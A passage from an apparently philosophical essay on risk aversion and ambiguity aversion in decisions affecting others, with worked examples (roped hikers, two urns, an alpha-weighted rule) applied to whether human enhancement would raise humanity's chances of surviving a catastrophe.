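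Pettigrew also argues that even people who don't mind risk should be cautious on behalf of others. In one example, eight hikers are roped together on a dangerous mountain. Five would want to climb on and three would want to turn back, but the leader has to decide without asking them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and infers that a decision that could harm others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too.

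Mogensen answers that this way of combining attitudes does not respect them. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have r(p) = p², so each values the toss at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and prefers to keep 5. But Pettigrew's method applies one shared attitude to total welfare, which would certainly rise from 10 to 11, so it favours the toss even though both people oppose it.

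The alternative is to work out how good the gamble is for each person and add up the results. This method fails when the decision affects who will exist, because a gamble has no clear value for somebody who may never be born. Mogensen tries a version that considers each possible population separately, but finds that it can rank an option lower merely because it might add a person with a life worth living. Respecting other people's attitudes to risk therefore gives little guidance about the distant future, or about reprogenetics, where parents choose which child to have.

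Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the hikers case more simply, by saying that the leader should not expose people to serious harm without their consent, whatever their attitudes to risk. This would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient even if she does not know how cautious the patient is. Their explanation seems better. If it is right, we need not adopt other people's caution, and Pettigrew's argument applies only to those who are already risk-averse.

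### When nobody knows the probabilities

All the rules so far assume that the decision maker has definite probabilities, but no factor in the enhancement argument has a well-measured one. Many people dislike poorly known probabilities more than low ones. Greaves and her colleagues illustrate this attitude, called ambiguity aversion, with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other holds 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins, although they have no reason to think that either colour is rarer in the second.

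One way to model this is to take every probability that the person considers possible, calculate the expected value for each, and combine the highest and lowest results:

Value = (1 − α) × highest + α × lowest

A person with an α above 0.5 gives more weight to the pessimistic figure. If she thinks that between 40 and 60 of the balls in the second urn are black, and her α is 0.75, she treats a bet on black as having a 45 per cent chance of winning (0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40%), so she prefers the known 50 per cent.

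The argument against enhancement is that trials have tested bed nets, while estimates of what reduces the risk from AI are mostly guesswork. When Duffy gave extra weight to the worst estimates of what each project would achieve, a high level of ambiguity aversion made the risky projects worse than doing nothing, while the conservative ones kept their scores. But Greaves and her colleagues point out that this argument, too, concerns only the donor's own effect. The size of the danger is already very uncertain, and a person who dislikes that uncertainty might welcome a project that reduces it.

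The earlier figures show how far the two attitudes can diverge. Suppose again that enhanced people arrive in time, save humanity in 10 per cent of the futures that would otherwise have ended in catastrophe, and cause a catastrophe in 6 per cent of those that would otherwise have been safe. The baseline risk of catastrophe could be anything from 10 to 90 per cent.

| | Baseline risk of 10% | Baseline risk of 90% | Value with α = 0.75 |
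|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without enhancement | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of survival with enhancement | 85.6% | 18.4% | 35.2% |
| Difference that enhancement makes | −4.4 points | +8.4 points | −1.2 points |

Someone who dislikes uncertainty about humanity's survival should favour enhancement, because it does the most good where the outlook is worst, but someone who dislikes uncertainty about her own effect should reject it, because she might make things worse.

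Difference-making ambiguity aversion can also defeat a group's own aims. In another example from Greaves and her colleagues, two women bet on the color of a ball, one on black and the other on red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn saves slightly more. If both bet on the unknown urn, exactly one of them will win, so they are certain to save the larger number. But each, thinking only of her own bet, may choose the known urn.

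The table's case for enhancement depends on treating the 10 and 6 per cent as known. If enhanced people might instead save between 0 and 20 per cent of the doomed futures and ruin between 0 and 12 per cent of the safe ones, the chance of survival with enhancement ranges from 8.8 to 92 per cent. Enhancement's value then falls to 29.6 per cent, just below the 30 per cent for doing nothing.
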